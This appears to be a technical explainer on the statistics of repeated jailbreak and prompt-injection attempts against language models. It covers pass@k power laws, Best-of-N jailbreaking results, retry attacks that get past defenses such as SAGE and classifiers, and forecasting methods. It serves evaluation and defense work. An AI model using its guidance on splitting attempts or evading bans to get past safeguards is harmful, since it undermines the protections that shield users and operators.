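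Retries use the same randomly chosen prompt for all k attempts. A miss on the first attempt is evidence that the prompt has a low rate, which makes a hit on the second less likely. The attempts are independent only if we know the prompt's own rate, not just the average.

Suppose one request in a set of 100 harmful requests always gets a harmful answer and the others never do. Someone who picks one request at random and tries it 100 times has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. If 100 people each pick a request at random and try it once, the chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer is 63.4%. If ten people each pick a request at random and try it ten times, the chance is 9.6%.

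Trying every prompt on the list once is certain to succeed. For a list of N prompts with one attempt at each, the chance of no hits is the product of the separate miss probabilities. This product is at most (1 − m)^N, where m is the mean hit rate, by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The chance of at least one hit is therefore at least 1 − (1 − m)^N. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for N different models that each try the same problem once, and the same algebra applies to N prompts. Differences between prompts therefore lower the at-least-once rate for retries and raise it for a single pass through a list.

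An operator who wants to know whether a harmful answer will appear in the next k conversations can convert the average rate, as long as the test prompts resemble real traffic and users rarely retry. ASR@k concerns repeated attempts at the same request, so it requires averaging the k-attempt success rate over prompts. Real traffic includes both separate requests and repeated attempts. Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who hides repeated attempts at one request among harmless requests. When the total number of requests is large, it affects their result only through the expected number of harmful attempts. For example, if one request in ten is harmful, 1,000 requests count as about 100 attempts.

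### Exponential for each prompt, a power law on average

For one prompt with a per-sample rate of p, the chance of no hits in k samples is (1 − p)^k, which decays exponentially as k grows. At a per-sample rate of 1%, that chance is 36.6% after 100 samples and 0.004% after 1,000.

Averages over many prompts fall much more slowly. Brown and colleagues (2024), working on mathematics problems, and Hughes and colleagues (2024), working on best-of-N attacks, separately found that

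−log(average at-least-once rate) ≈ a k^(−b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. When the at-least-once rate is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to the miss rate, which is the average chance that a prompt gives no hits in k attempts. The right side is a power law: every tenfold increase in k divides it by the same number, 10^b. With b = 0.4 that number is about 2.5, whether k goes from 100 to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

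Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how the average miss rate can follow a power law when each prompt's miss rate decays exponentially. After k attempts, prompts with rates well above 1/k have almost certainly produced a hit, and prompts with rates well below 1/k almost certainly have not. The average miss rate is therefore roughly the share of prompts with rates below 1/k. A tenfold increase in k lowers that threshold tenfold. If many of the remaining prompts still lie below each new threshold, the average miss rate falls slowly, even though each prompt's own miss rate falls quickly once k is large enough to make a hit likely.

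Their theorem makes this exact. Let f(p) be the density of per-sample rates over the prompts, so that the area under f between two rates is the share of prompts between them. Suppose that near zero

f(p) ≈ C p^(b − 1)

for some positive constants b and C. Then for large k

−log(average at-least-once rate) ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. In words, if the density near zero behaves like p to the power b − 1, the miss rate falls like k to the power −b. The rest of the distribution does not affect the exponent.

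*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation. The miss rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k f(p) over all p. When k is large, only rates of around 1/k or less contribute much, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Substituting p = z/k turns the integral into

C k^(−b) ∫ z^(b − 1) e^(−z) dz

with z running from zero to infinity. The remaining integral is the definition of Γ(b).

If the density is flat and positive near zero, b is 1. For instance, rates spread evenly between 0% and 100% give a miss rate of exactly 1/(k + 1). When b is below 1, the prompts' rates are concentrated near zero, and the miss rate falls more slowly as k grows.

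Some distributions of rates do not give a power law. If every prompt has the same rate, or if the rates are spread evenly above some minimum greater than zero, the average miss rate decays exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds an intermediate case in which rates can be arbitrarily close to zero, but their density near zero shrinks faster than any power of the rate p. The miss rate then falls faster than any power law, but not necessarily exponentially.

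Schaeffer and colleagues also prove a converse. If the left side of the law behaves like A k^(−b) for large k, then the density near zero must behave like A p^(b − 1)/Γ(b). This result needs what they call mild regularity assumptions, which rule out a group of prompts at exactly zero and a density that oscillates wildly near zero. Even without the condition on oscillation, Karamata's theorem implies that the share of prompts with rates below a small threshold x is about A x^b/Γ(b + 1). An observed power law is therefore informative about prompts too hard to measure one by one, provided that it continues beyond the range of k tested.

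The theorem describes a continuous distribution, but a benchmark has a finite number of prompts. If all of their rates are above zero, one prompt has the lowest rate, and for large enough k the average miss rate is effectively that prompt's exponential curve divided by the number of prompts. If some rates are zero, the average miss rate levels off above zero instead. So on a real benchmark, a power law can hold only over a range of k.

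### The evidence from mathematics and harmful requests

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on data from Brown and colleagues and from Hughes and colleagues. In the mathematics data, the Pythia models, a family of small open models, attempted 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The attack data covered 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, put to versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini and to Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta.

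For each problem or request plotted separately, −log of the at-least-once rate fell exponentially with k, while the average over all of them usually followed a power law. The separate curves are weaker evidence than they look, because the paper's appendix describes computing such a curve from the number of successes on a problem, using Chen and colleagues' formula. When k is well below n, that formula gives a nearly exponential curve however many successes there were, even if successive attempts were not independent.

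The distribution of rates is better evidence. In both datasets it had the predicted tail towards zero. Schaeffer and colleagues then estimated each exponent in two ways. First they fitted a line to the average curve, and then they fitted a distribution to the single-attempt rates and calculated the exponent from its tail. The two estimates agreed closely for the Pythia models and less closely for the attacks. This agreement supports the account of where the exponent comes from, but because both estimates used the same samples, it does not show that the power law continues to larger k.

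The fitted exponents were all well below 1. They rose steadily with model size for the Pythia models, from 0.19 to 0.37, and ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 for text attacks on six commercial models. Ten times as many attempts reduce −log of the attack success rate by a factor of only 1.8 at an exponent of 0.26, and 3.1 at 0.49.

Llama 3 8B was the exception. Its attack success rate rose faster than any power law allows, although each individual request still followed an exponential. The attack had succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, so no extremely resistant requests remained to slow the average's rise. The theory predicts this departure, which makes it some of the best evidence in the paper. The result also suggests that other models would deviate from the power law at larger k, once an attack had succeeded on every request it could break.

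It is less clear why the rates are distributed this way. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to be interested in results that show a neat power law. Under either explanation, the exponent partly depends on the choice of prompts, so removing the hardest tenth of a benchmark could change the exponent even if the model stayed the same.

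### A closed form for Beta-distributed rates

The Beta distribution is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 for which the average has an exact formula. It has two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1) and its mean is α/(α + β). *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used it to describe pass@k curves and found a power-law decay in the average failure probability. Feng and colleagues apply it to attacks, with each harmful request's success rate drawn from a Beta distribution. The at-least-once rate is then

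1 − [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)]

The fraction is the miss rate, and it is easier to understand as a product of k factors:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt misses, given that all earlier attempts missed. The factors rise towards 1 as misses accumulate.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation of 159 requests. The mean per-sample rate is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%.

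| k | At least once, averaged over prompts | Mean rate put into 1 − (1 − p)^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | practically 100% |

At k = 1,000, converting the mean implies that essentially every request gets a harmful answer, but more than one in ten still has received none. About 30% of the requests in this distribution have per-sample rates below 1%, and about 12% have rates below 0.1%. These shares are close to the miss rates of 26.4% at k = 100 and 10.6% at k = 1,000, as the 1/k rule of thumb predicts.

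The first attempt at a randomly chosen request succeeds 9.1% of the time. If it succeeds, a second attempt at the same request succeeds 25.9% of the time, because the request is probably an easy one. After 100 misses in a row, the next attempt has a 0.38% chance of success, and after 1,000 it has a 0.04% chance. The chance falls because the easy requests drop out of the group with no successes, while the difficulty of each request stays the same.

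For large k the miss rate is approximately [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] k^(−α), so α corresponds to b in the theorem. Here the approximate miss rate is 1.69 k^(−0.4), which gives an at-least-once rate of 73.2% at k = 100, close to the exact 73.6%. At k = 10 it gives 32.7%, compared with the exact 40.7%, and at k = 1 it gives a negative probability. Feng and colleagues correct for small k by replacing k with k + β + (α − 1)/2, which here is k + 3.7. The corrected approximation gives 9.0% at k = 1 and 40.7% at k = 10.

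The miss rate falls faster when α is larger. At one point, Feng and colleagues say that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, which contradicts their own formula.

The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption, and real rates can depart from it at both ends. At the upper end, Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of their distributions stopped at a maximum such as 1% or 10%, so they needed a third parameter for the maximum to fit them well. This does not change the exponent, which depends only on the rates near zero. At the lower end, a Beta distribution gives no request a rate of exactly zero, so its at-least-once rate approaches 100% as k grows, but a filter might block some requests every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of the requests can never succeed, and the at-least-once rate then levels off at 1 − π. If 10% of the requests were unbreakable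 and the rest followed the distribution above, the at-least-once rate at k = 1,000 would be 80.4%. No finite number of attempts can distinguish an unbreakable request from one with a sufficiently small rate.

### How rankings reverse

Wang and colleagues use hypothetical success rates for two models on three problems to show how a larger k can reverse a ranking. One model solves the problems with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the other with 5%, 10% and 25%.

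| k | Rates of 0.1%, 70%, 90% | Rates of 5%, 10%, 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.4% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 11 | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| 100 | 69.8% | 99.8% |

The model that starts at 53.4% soon solves its two easy problems and then barely improves until k is in the hundreds. Wang and colleagues put the crossing at roughly k = 20, but calculating it from their rates gives k = 11.

Feng and colleagues tested two real attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with requests from HarmBench and found that their ranking reversed as the number of attempts grew. ADV-LLM uses a model trained to write text that is added to the request, while text augmentation randomly changes letters and capitalization. Text augmentation had the lower success rate with one attempt but the higher rate by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. This is what one would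 expect if ADV-LLM works well on some requests but hardly ever on a sizable group of others. If real attackers can retry, someone who compared the attacks at one attempt would have recommended defending against the wrong one.

The order also depends on the target. Against Llama 3.1 8B, with the same judge, ADV-LLM succeeded on all requests within 1,000 attempts and text augmentation on 97.6%. Feng and colleagues used a version of ADV-LLM trained on a closely related Llama model, which may explain its advantage there. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports another pair of attacks whose order reversed when the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

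Training can produce the same effect within one model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) compares models before and after training that rewards verifiably correct answers, and warns that pass@1 and pass@k at large k can move in opposite directions. It therefore reports the whole curve from k = 1 to k = 256, with 256 samples per problem. At k = 256, the score uses every sample at once, so a single correct sample can change a problem's score from 0% to 100%. A small difference there is therefore less reliable than the same difference at k = 16.

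*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) gives a condition that rules out a reversal. It defines Cover@τ as the share of tasks that a model solves with a per-sample rate of at least τ. If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as the other's at every threshold τ, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. This follows because pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) at threshold τ. At k = 1 the weights are equal. At k = 100, thresholds below 1% carry 63% of the weight, so pass@100 mostly measures how many tasks the model can solve even rarely.

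In Wang and colleagues' example, the second model solves all three problems at least 5% of the time, while the first solves only two that often. At a threshold of 50%, the first model still solves two problems and the second solves none, so their Cover@τ curves cross. The curves must cross for the models' ranking to reverse as k changes, but a crossing doesn't guarantee a reversal, because a model can be behind at some thresholds and still have the higher weighted average at every k.

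## How attack success grows with repeated sampling

Much of the later work on repeated attacks builds on an experiment in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sent each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench to a model up to 10,000 times at temperature 1, with new random changes to the spelling and capitalization each time, and stopped at the first harmful answer. GPT-4o judged the responses, and people checked the ones it flagged. The models date from 2024, so the figures are out of date, but the shape of the curves is still relevant.

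When asked once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests, or one of the 159. With repeated, varied attempts the rates were much higher:

| Attempts per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.5% | 41.8% | 57.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 41.2% | 49.4% | 65.8% | 11.1% |
| 1,000 | 62.7% | 74.4% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
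| 10,000 | 78.0% | 88.7% | 92.5% | 49.7% |

For the first three models, the success rate after 100 attempts was more than half the rate after 10,000. Attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro took more attempts to succeed, and its rate was still climbing quickly at the end. The same requests tended to be hard for every model, and the rank correlation of request difficulty between two models was typically 0.6 to 0.8. This spread in per-request success rates produces a power law when averaged across requests.

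### Curves from stored attempts

Hughes and colleagues ran the attack once per request, so a raw curve would depend on how early each success happened to come. To smooth the curve without collecting new responses from the models, they simulated 100 further runs from the stored results. For each request, they drew stored attempts at random without replacement until they reached the successful one, then averaged over the runs.

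The method overestimates success when k is smaller than n, the number of attempts in a successful run. Each such run stopped at its first success, so a random draw of k stored attempts includes that one hit with probability k/n. This matches the one-hit case of Chen and colleagues' estimator, but that estimator requires the evaluator to fix n in advance. Stopping at the hit leaves out the misses that would have followed it. A request with a per-sample rate of 0.1% has a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but this resampling would give about 28% on average.

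The effect on the published averages is smaller but noticeable. Hughes and colleagues report that the first successes were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. On that assumption, the published 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 attempts is about ten points too high, and the true rate was nearer 31%. The figures at 10,000 attempts are unaffected because they use the whole of every run. The true curves therefore probably start lower and rise more steeply than the published ones.

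### Redrawing the response and varying the prompt

In each attempt of a best-of-N attack, the attacker changes the prompt and the model randomly samples a new response. To separate these two effects, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times unchanged, still at temperature 1.

With varied prompts, at least one of 500 attempts succeeded on 24% of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4o. Repeating the plain request succeeded on only about 7%, 2.5% and 19%, respectively, judging by the ratios in the paper. The paper's text gives 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude, but its cost table lists 66.0% for GPT-4o and 56.6% for Claude, so the text almost certainly swapped the two names. The resampling flaw may add ten points to Claude's figure with varied prompts, far too little to explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

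Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack works because it varies the input, not because any particular change is effective. Their comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the plain request is only one prompt and a typical misspelled version might have a higher success rate. If so, resending a single misspelled version 500 times could also beat resending the plain one.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a formula that keeps the two sources apart. Suppose an attacker writes N variations of a request and draws M responses to each. If a response to variation v is harmful with probability p_v, then all M responses to it are safe with probability (1 − p_v)^M. The average of this over all possible variations is the chance that a randomly chosen variation yields nothing. N independently chosen variations all yield nothing with that average raised to the power N, so for one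 request

P(at least one harmful answer) = 1 − [average over v of (1 − p_v)^M]^N

The attack success rate is this probability averaged over the requests. Setting M = 1 gives the usual best-of-N attack, and setting N = 1 gives repeated sampling from one randomly chosen variation.

For example, suppose that one variation in ten produces a harmful answer 30% of the time and the others never do. An attacker who can afford 100 responses could divide them in several ways:

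| Variations, N | Responses to each, M | At least one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 64.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 10.0% |

For a fixed total number of responses, drawing one response per variation is never worse than any other split, by Jensen's inequality. Drawing several responses to each variation can be more efficient only if producing a new variation takes more computing power than drawing another response to an old one. Biroli finds that some attacks that draw several responses per variation (M above 1) do use less computing power.

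Biroli tested the formula on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to the numerical form of the prompt inside the model. Biroli also disputes the power law. In Biroli's model of the attack, the exponent rises slowly as N grows, so the miss rate eventually falls faster than any fixed power. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a change from slow polynomial to exponential growth when the attacker injects text. Biroli argues that the reported change could simply reflect the limited number of requests in the dataset.

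### When redrawing is enough

Repeated sampling did little for plain requests in 2024, but it can be very effective against some defenses. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SAGE, a defense that instructs the model to assess a request before answering it. They tried 100 harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 100 times each. Randomly changing the spelling succeeded at least once on 3 requests. Disguising each request in a fixed way and resending it unchanged succeeded at least once on 67, though only 4.7% of single attempts worked. Under a stricter standard that required usable detail, the fixed disguise succeeded on 24.

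Retries make the disguise more effective because the model judges the request as part of its randomly sampled output, so each attempt produces a new verdict. A separate classifier normally returns the same verdict on the same text, so resending that text helps little. But varying the prompt while keeping the disguise fixed raised the number of requests that got past a classifier from 13 to 57.

A defense can therefore stop nearly every attempt and still fail against a persistent attacker. On another open model, Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and a classifier stopped 95.6%, so attempts got past the classifier about twenty times as often. But when each request was tried 100 times, 12 requests got past SAGE at least once and 10 got past the classifier, a difference that could easily be chance. The roughly 20 successes against SAGE were spread over 12 requests, while the roughly 440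 against the classifier were concentrated in 10.

Repeated sampling works only if something random changes between attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that an early version of their test had sent a fixed prompt to a model at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so the 100 attempts at each request were in effect one attempt copied 100 times. They recommend checking what share of the responses are distinct.

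### Luck or a reliable weakness

Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had worked once and sent each another 100 times. Their paper gives different figures for how often these prompts worked again at temperature 1: about 20% in the introduction, 30% for text prompts in the main text, and 32% in the caption of the results table. The six models in that table average 28.6%, ranging from 14.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The introduction's lower figure may include image and audio attacks, which worked again 25% and 15% of the time, respectively.

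Hughes and colleagues read this as a sign that the attack exploits randomness and does not discover reliable weaknesses. Randomness is only part of the explanation, because the search must also have found versions of the prompt that work unusually well. If all variations of a request had the same per-sample rate, a prompt that had worked once would be no more likely to work again than any other. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about half of the requests still failed after 250 attempts, which suggests typical rates well below 1%, far lower than the repeat rate of 46%.

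Such a prompt is worth keeping for an attacker, because one with a 46% rate needs about two tries on average to work again. A developer who tests a reported attack once and gets a refusal has learned little, because at the average repeat rate, 71% of single retests would fail even though the attack is real.

### Current models

Most of the recent figures that give attack success at more than one number of attempts are for prompt injection, and most come from Anthropic. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat listed Anthropic as the only one of four large developers to publish prompt injection results in this form.

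Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, includes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. It covers 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that people had submitted to public competitions. These are the rates at which an attacker finds at least one success:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
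| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. For the Claude models, the rates grow almost in proportion to the number of attempts, as the kp shortcut predicts when kp is small. Growth slows as kp gets larger. Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, had a single-attempt rate of 4.7%. If every scenario had that rate, the model would reach 38% at 10 attempts and 99% at 100. The figures in The Decoder, for a different set of strong attacks, were 33.6% and 63%, which is slightly lower at 10 attempts and much lower at 100.

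A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks can rise when the list changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts was 2.0% when Anthropic released the model. The September card lists 4.8% for the same model, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

Attackers who adapt do far better. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. The Anthropic card reports both kinds of rate, with and without probes, which are detectors that look for injected instructions in the text an agent reads. With extended reasoning on, the results were:

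| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The probes cut the per-sample attack success rate against Opus 5 by a factor of five, but they did not reduce the number of scenarios broken at least once in 200 attempts. An earlier, weaker version of the attacker succeeded on only 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5 without probes, yet it still broke 27 of the 40 scenarios.

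All the successful attacks recorded for Fable 5.1 came from the roughly 64% of requests that a safety classifier passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success, although the classifier may have left it the easier ones.

Attack success depends on the setting as well as the model. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

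A test's name doesn't always make clear which rate it reports. Anthropic tested its browser extension against what it called a "Best-of-N" attacker, which had 100 attempts per environment, but the published rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards is the share of individual attacks that succeeded.

### Whether enough attempts break any model

In a Gray Swan competition that Dziemian (2026) describes, 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt injection attempts on 13 leading models and broke all of them. This result and the rising curves suggest, but do not prove, that enough attempts will break any model.

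If a model samples from its full vocabulary, every token has some positive probability, and so does every harmful answer. The chance of getting a harmful answer at least once in k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance per attempt, therefore approaches 100% as k grows. But the number of attempts needed can be impractically large. If a harmful answer has to begin with ten tokens that each have a probability of one in a thousand, p is at most 10^−30, and a 50% chance of success would take at least about 7 × 10^29 attempts. At a billion attempts per second, that is more than a thousand times the age of the universe. Some systems also make p exactly zero for a given prompt, for instance with a filter that always blocks it.

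The fitted curves can't show whether the attack would eventually succeed on every request, because a power law of the kind used always predicts success rates approaching 100% as the number of samples, N, grows, whatever the data. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the attack may eventually succeed on any request, but note that this needs confirmation at larger N. Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood 10,000 attempts on 35 of the 159 requests. For each of those, the rule of three puts the per-sample rate below about 0.03%, so the true rate could be zero.

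Cost limits how many times an attacker can sample. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues spent about $14 on 100 attempts per request on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about $1,350 on 10,000, including the judge. Spending about a hundred times as much nearly doubled the success rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt with 500 tokens each way costs 2.4 cents, so a 50% chance of getting at least one one-in-a-million answer costs about $17,000. For a one-in-a-billion answer, it costs about $17 million.

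Providers can also limit how fast an account sends requests, or ban it. If each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d, the chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / [p + (1 − p)d]

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (p) and a 1% chance of getting the account banned (d), an attacker who keeps trying until banned has a 9.1% chance of succeeding. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 61%, so bans work only if new accounts are hard to get. Bans can't protect models whose weights anyone can download and run privately.

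Prompt injection weakens these limits because the attacker only has to plant the text, while the victim's account sends the requests and is charged for the tokens. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

Defenders reply that the tests unrealistically favor the attacker. Anthropic calls its own adaptive tests "deliberately permissive", because the attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are fair reasons not to treat "40 of 40" as a forecast of real break-ins, but they apply less to attackers who can rehearse on their own copy of a product and then use only the prompts that worked.

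The choice of attack also matters more than the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues' method succeeded on 5% of requests to Cygnet, a hardened model, with up to 6,000 attempts at each. Adding instructions tailored to Cygnet raised this to 67%. Combining the method with another known attack reduced the attempts needed for a 74% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. A curve that flattens out may therefore show only the limits of one attack. Willison (2026) similarly argues that an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts is not guaranteed to withstand a more sophisticated attacker.

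Anthropic reports that none of the ten attempts in each of 110 browser-agent scenarios succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will face, the share in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds could still be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. The test also used attacks that had worked against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the attacker did not adapt them to Fable 5.1.

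## Forecasting beyond the number of samples drawn

Drawing many samples per prompt is expensive, so evaluators would like to predict the at-least-once rate for values of k larger than n, the number of samples they drew per prompt. The unbiased estimator is undefined when k exceeds n. A simple substitute is to use each prompt's observed hit rate, c/n, as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k and then average the results over the prompts. This avoids applying the formula to the average rate across prompts, but it assumes that a prompt with no observed hits can never produce one. A request with a per-sample rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of producing no hits in 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

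Without an assumption about how the rates are distributed, an evaluator can forecast very little beyond the number of attempts made. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) uses Jensen's inequality to derive limits. If the average miss rate after n attempts is q, then after k attempts (k above n) it lies between q^(k/n) and q. It equals the lower limit if every prompt has the same rate, and the upper limit if every rate is either 0% or 100%. In Feng and colleagues' simulated requests, with Beta parameters 0.4 and 4, the miss rate after 100 attempts is 26.4%, so the limits after 1,000 attempts are 0.00016% and 26.4%. Forecasting methods narrow this range by assuming a shape for the distribution of rates, and they differ mainly in that shape.

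### A straight line in logarithms

Hughes and colleagues forecast attack success from their power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(−log ASR) = log a − b log N

so a plot of the left side against log N is a straight line with slope −b. To fit it, they took the success rate at logarithmically spaced values of N, so that the many points at large N would not dominate, dropped the first five points and ran an ordinary regression. They repeated this for 100 resampled runs and averaged the predictions.

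Two measurements are enough to illustrate the method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 41.2% of requests within 100 attempts and 62.7% within 1,000. The negative logarithms of these rates are 0.887 and 0.467, so the tenfold increase in attempts multiplied the negative logarithm by 0.526. Another tenfold increase should multiply it by 0.526 again, to 0.246, which corresponds to a success rate of 78.2%. The measured rate at 10,000 attempts was 78.0%. The same calculation for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro is off by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points.

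Hughes and colleagues report an average forecast error of 4.6 points when they fit the full regression on up to 1,000 attempts. The error was 4.4 points for text attacks at 10,000 attempts, and 6.3 for image attacks and 2.5 for audio attacks at 7,200. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with high attack success rates.

These tests probably make the method look more accurate than it is. Because of the flaw in how Hughes and colleagues resampled their runs, the published rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts already contain some information about later successes. The two-point calculation uses those rates, and the forecasts in the paper may have the same problem.

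Kazdan and colleagues object to fitting such curves by ordinary regression, which assumes that the points are independent and have equal variances. Estimates for different k computed from the same samples violate both assumptions.

Another of their objections would hold even with perfect data. A power law may describe only large values of k, and an evaluator with a small budget sees only small ones. Suppose the miss rate is

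0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.2

The first term dominates at small k and the second at large k. The miss rate is 90% at k = 1 and 14.3% at k = 10. A power law through those two points predicts a miss rate of 0.36% at k = 1,000, but the true rate is 2.6%, about seven times as high.

Kazdan and colleagues also found that regression often predicted pass rates above 100%. Hughes and colleagues' formula cannot do this, because it sets the negative logarithm of the rate equal to a power law, which is never negative, and a rate above 100% would have a negative value there. The regression written out in Kazdan and colleagues' paper is cruder and fits log(pass@k) itself as a straight line in log k, so its poor results are weak evidence against Hughes and colleagues' line.

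### Fitting the distribution of rates to the counts

Kazdan and colleagues replace the curve with a model of the counts behind it. They assume that the prompts' rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The probability that a randomly chosen prompt gives c hits in n samples is then

C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). This is the beta-binomial distribution. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all the prompts, finds the α and β that make the product largest, and puts them into the closed form for the at-least-once rate.

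The formula improves on simpler fits because of how it handles prompts with no hits. Zero hits in ten samples is quite likely at a rate of 5% and almost certain at 0.01%, and the formula weights both possibilities correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues had instead binned the observed shares and fitted a distribution to the bins. Kazdan and colleagues, including Schaeffer, found that this put too much weight on rates near zero and so underestimated pass@k at large k.

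Because each prompt can have its own n, the evaluator is free to spend more samples where they matter. At large k it makes no difference whether an easy problem has a rate of 25% or 75%, since both are practically certain to produce a hit. The rule is to sample next from the prompt with the fewest successes so far, choosing the one with the fewest attempts if several are tied. As a justification, Kazdan and colleagues calculate how someone who already knew the rates would divide a large budget to minimize the variance of the simple c/n forecast. Each prompt's share would be proportional to

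√[p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)]

which is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.05% for k = 1,000. The practical rule moves samples in that direction, but it has a weakness when some prompts have a rate of exactly zero. Once every other prompt has produced a hit, the rule spends the whole remaining budget on the ones that never will. The proof that the method converges assumes that there are no such prompts.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the methods on stored results with 10,000 samples for each of roughly 100 to 200 problems or requests from a programming benchmark, the MATH benchmark and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. In one comparison, each method had 10,000 samples in total, or about 50 to 100 per problem. The beta-binomial forecasts were closest to the true values across models and datasets. It was hard to tell from the real data how much of the improvement came from the sampling rule, but the rule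 helped a great deal in a simulation where one problem had a rate of 0.01% and the rest had rates between 10% and 30%.

Kazdan and colleagues show that if the Beta shape is wrong, the forecast may not match the true rate even with unlimited samples, because the method settles on the best-fitting Beta distribution. Their test also doesn't cover very rare behaviors, because 10,000 samples are too few to measure rates below about 0.01%. They note that AI companies need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude higher.

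### Scaling up from the last measured rate

Feng and colleagues fit the same beta-binomial distribution in a method they call SABER, but their preferred version uses only one of its two parameters. For large k the miss rate under a Beta distribution is proportional to k^(−α), so the evaluator can start from the rate measured at n attempts and scale the remainder:

forecast of ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

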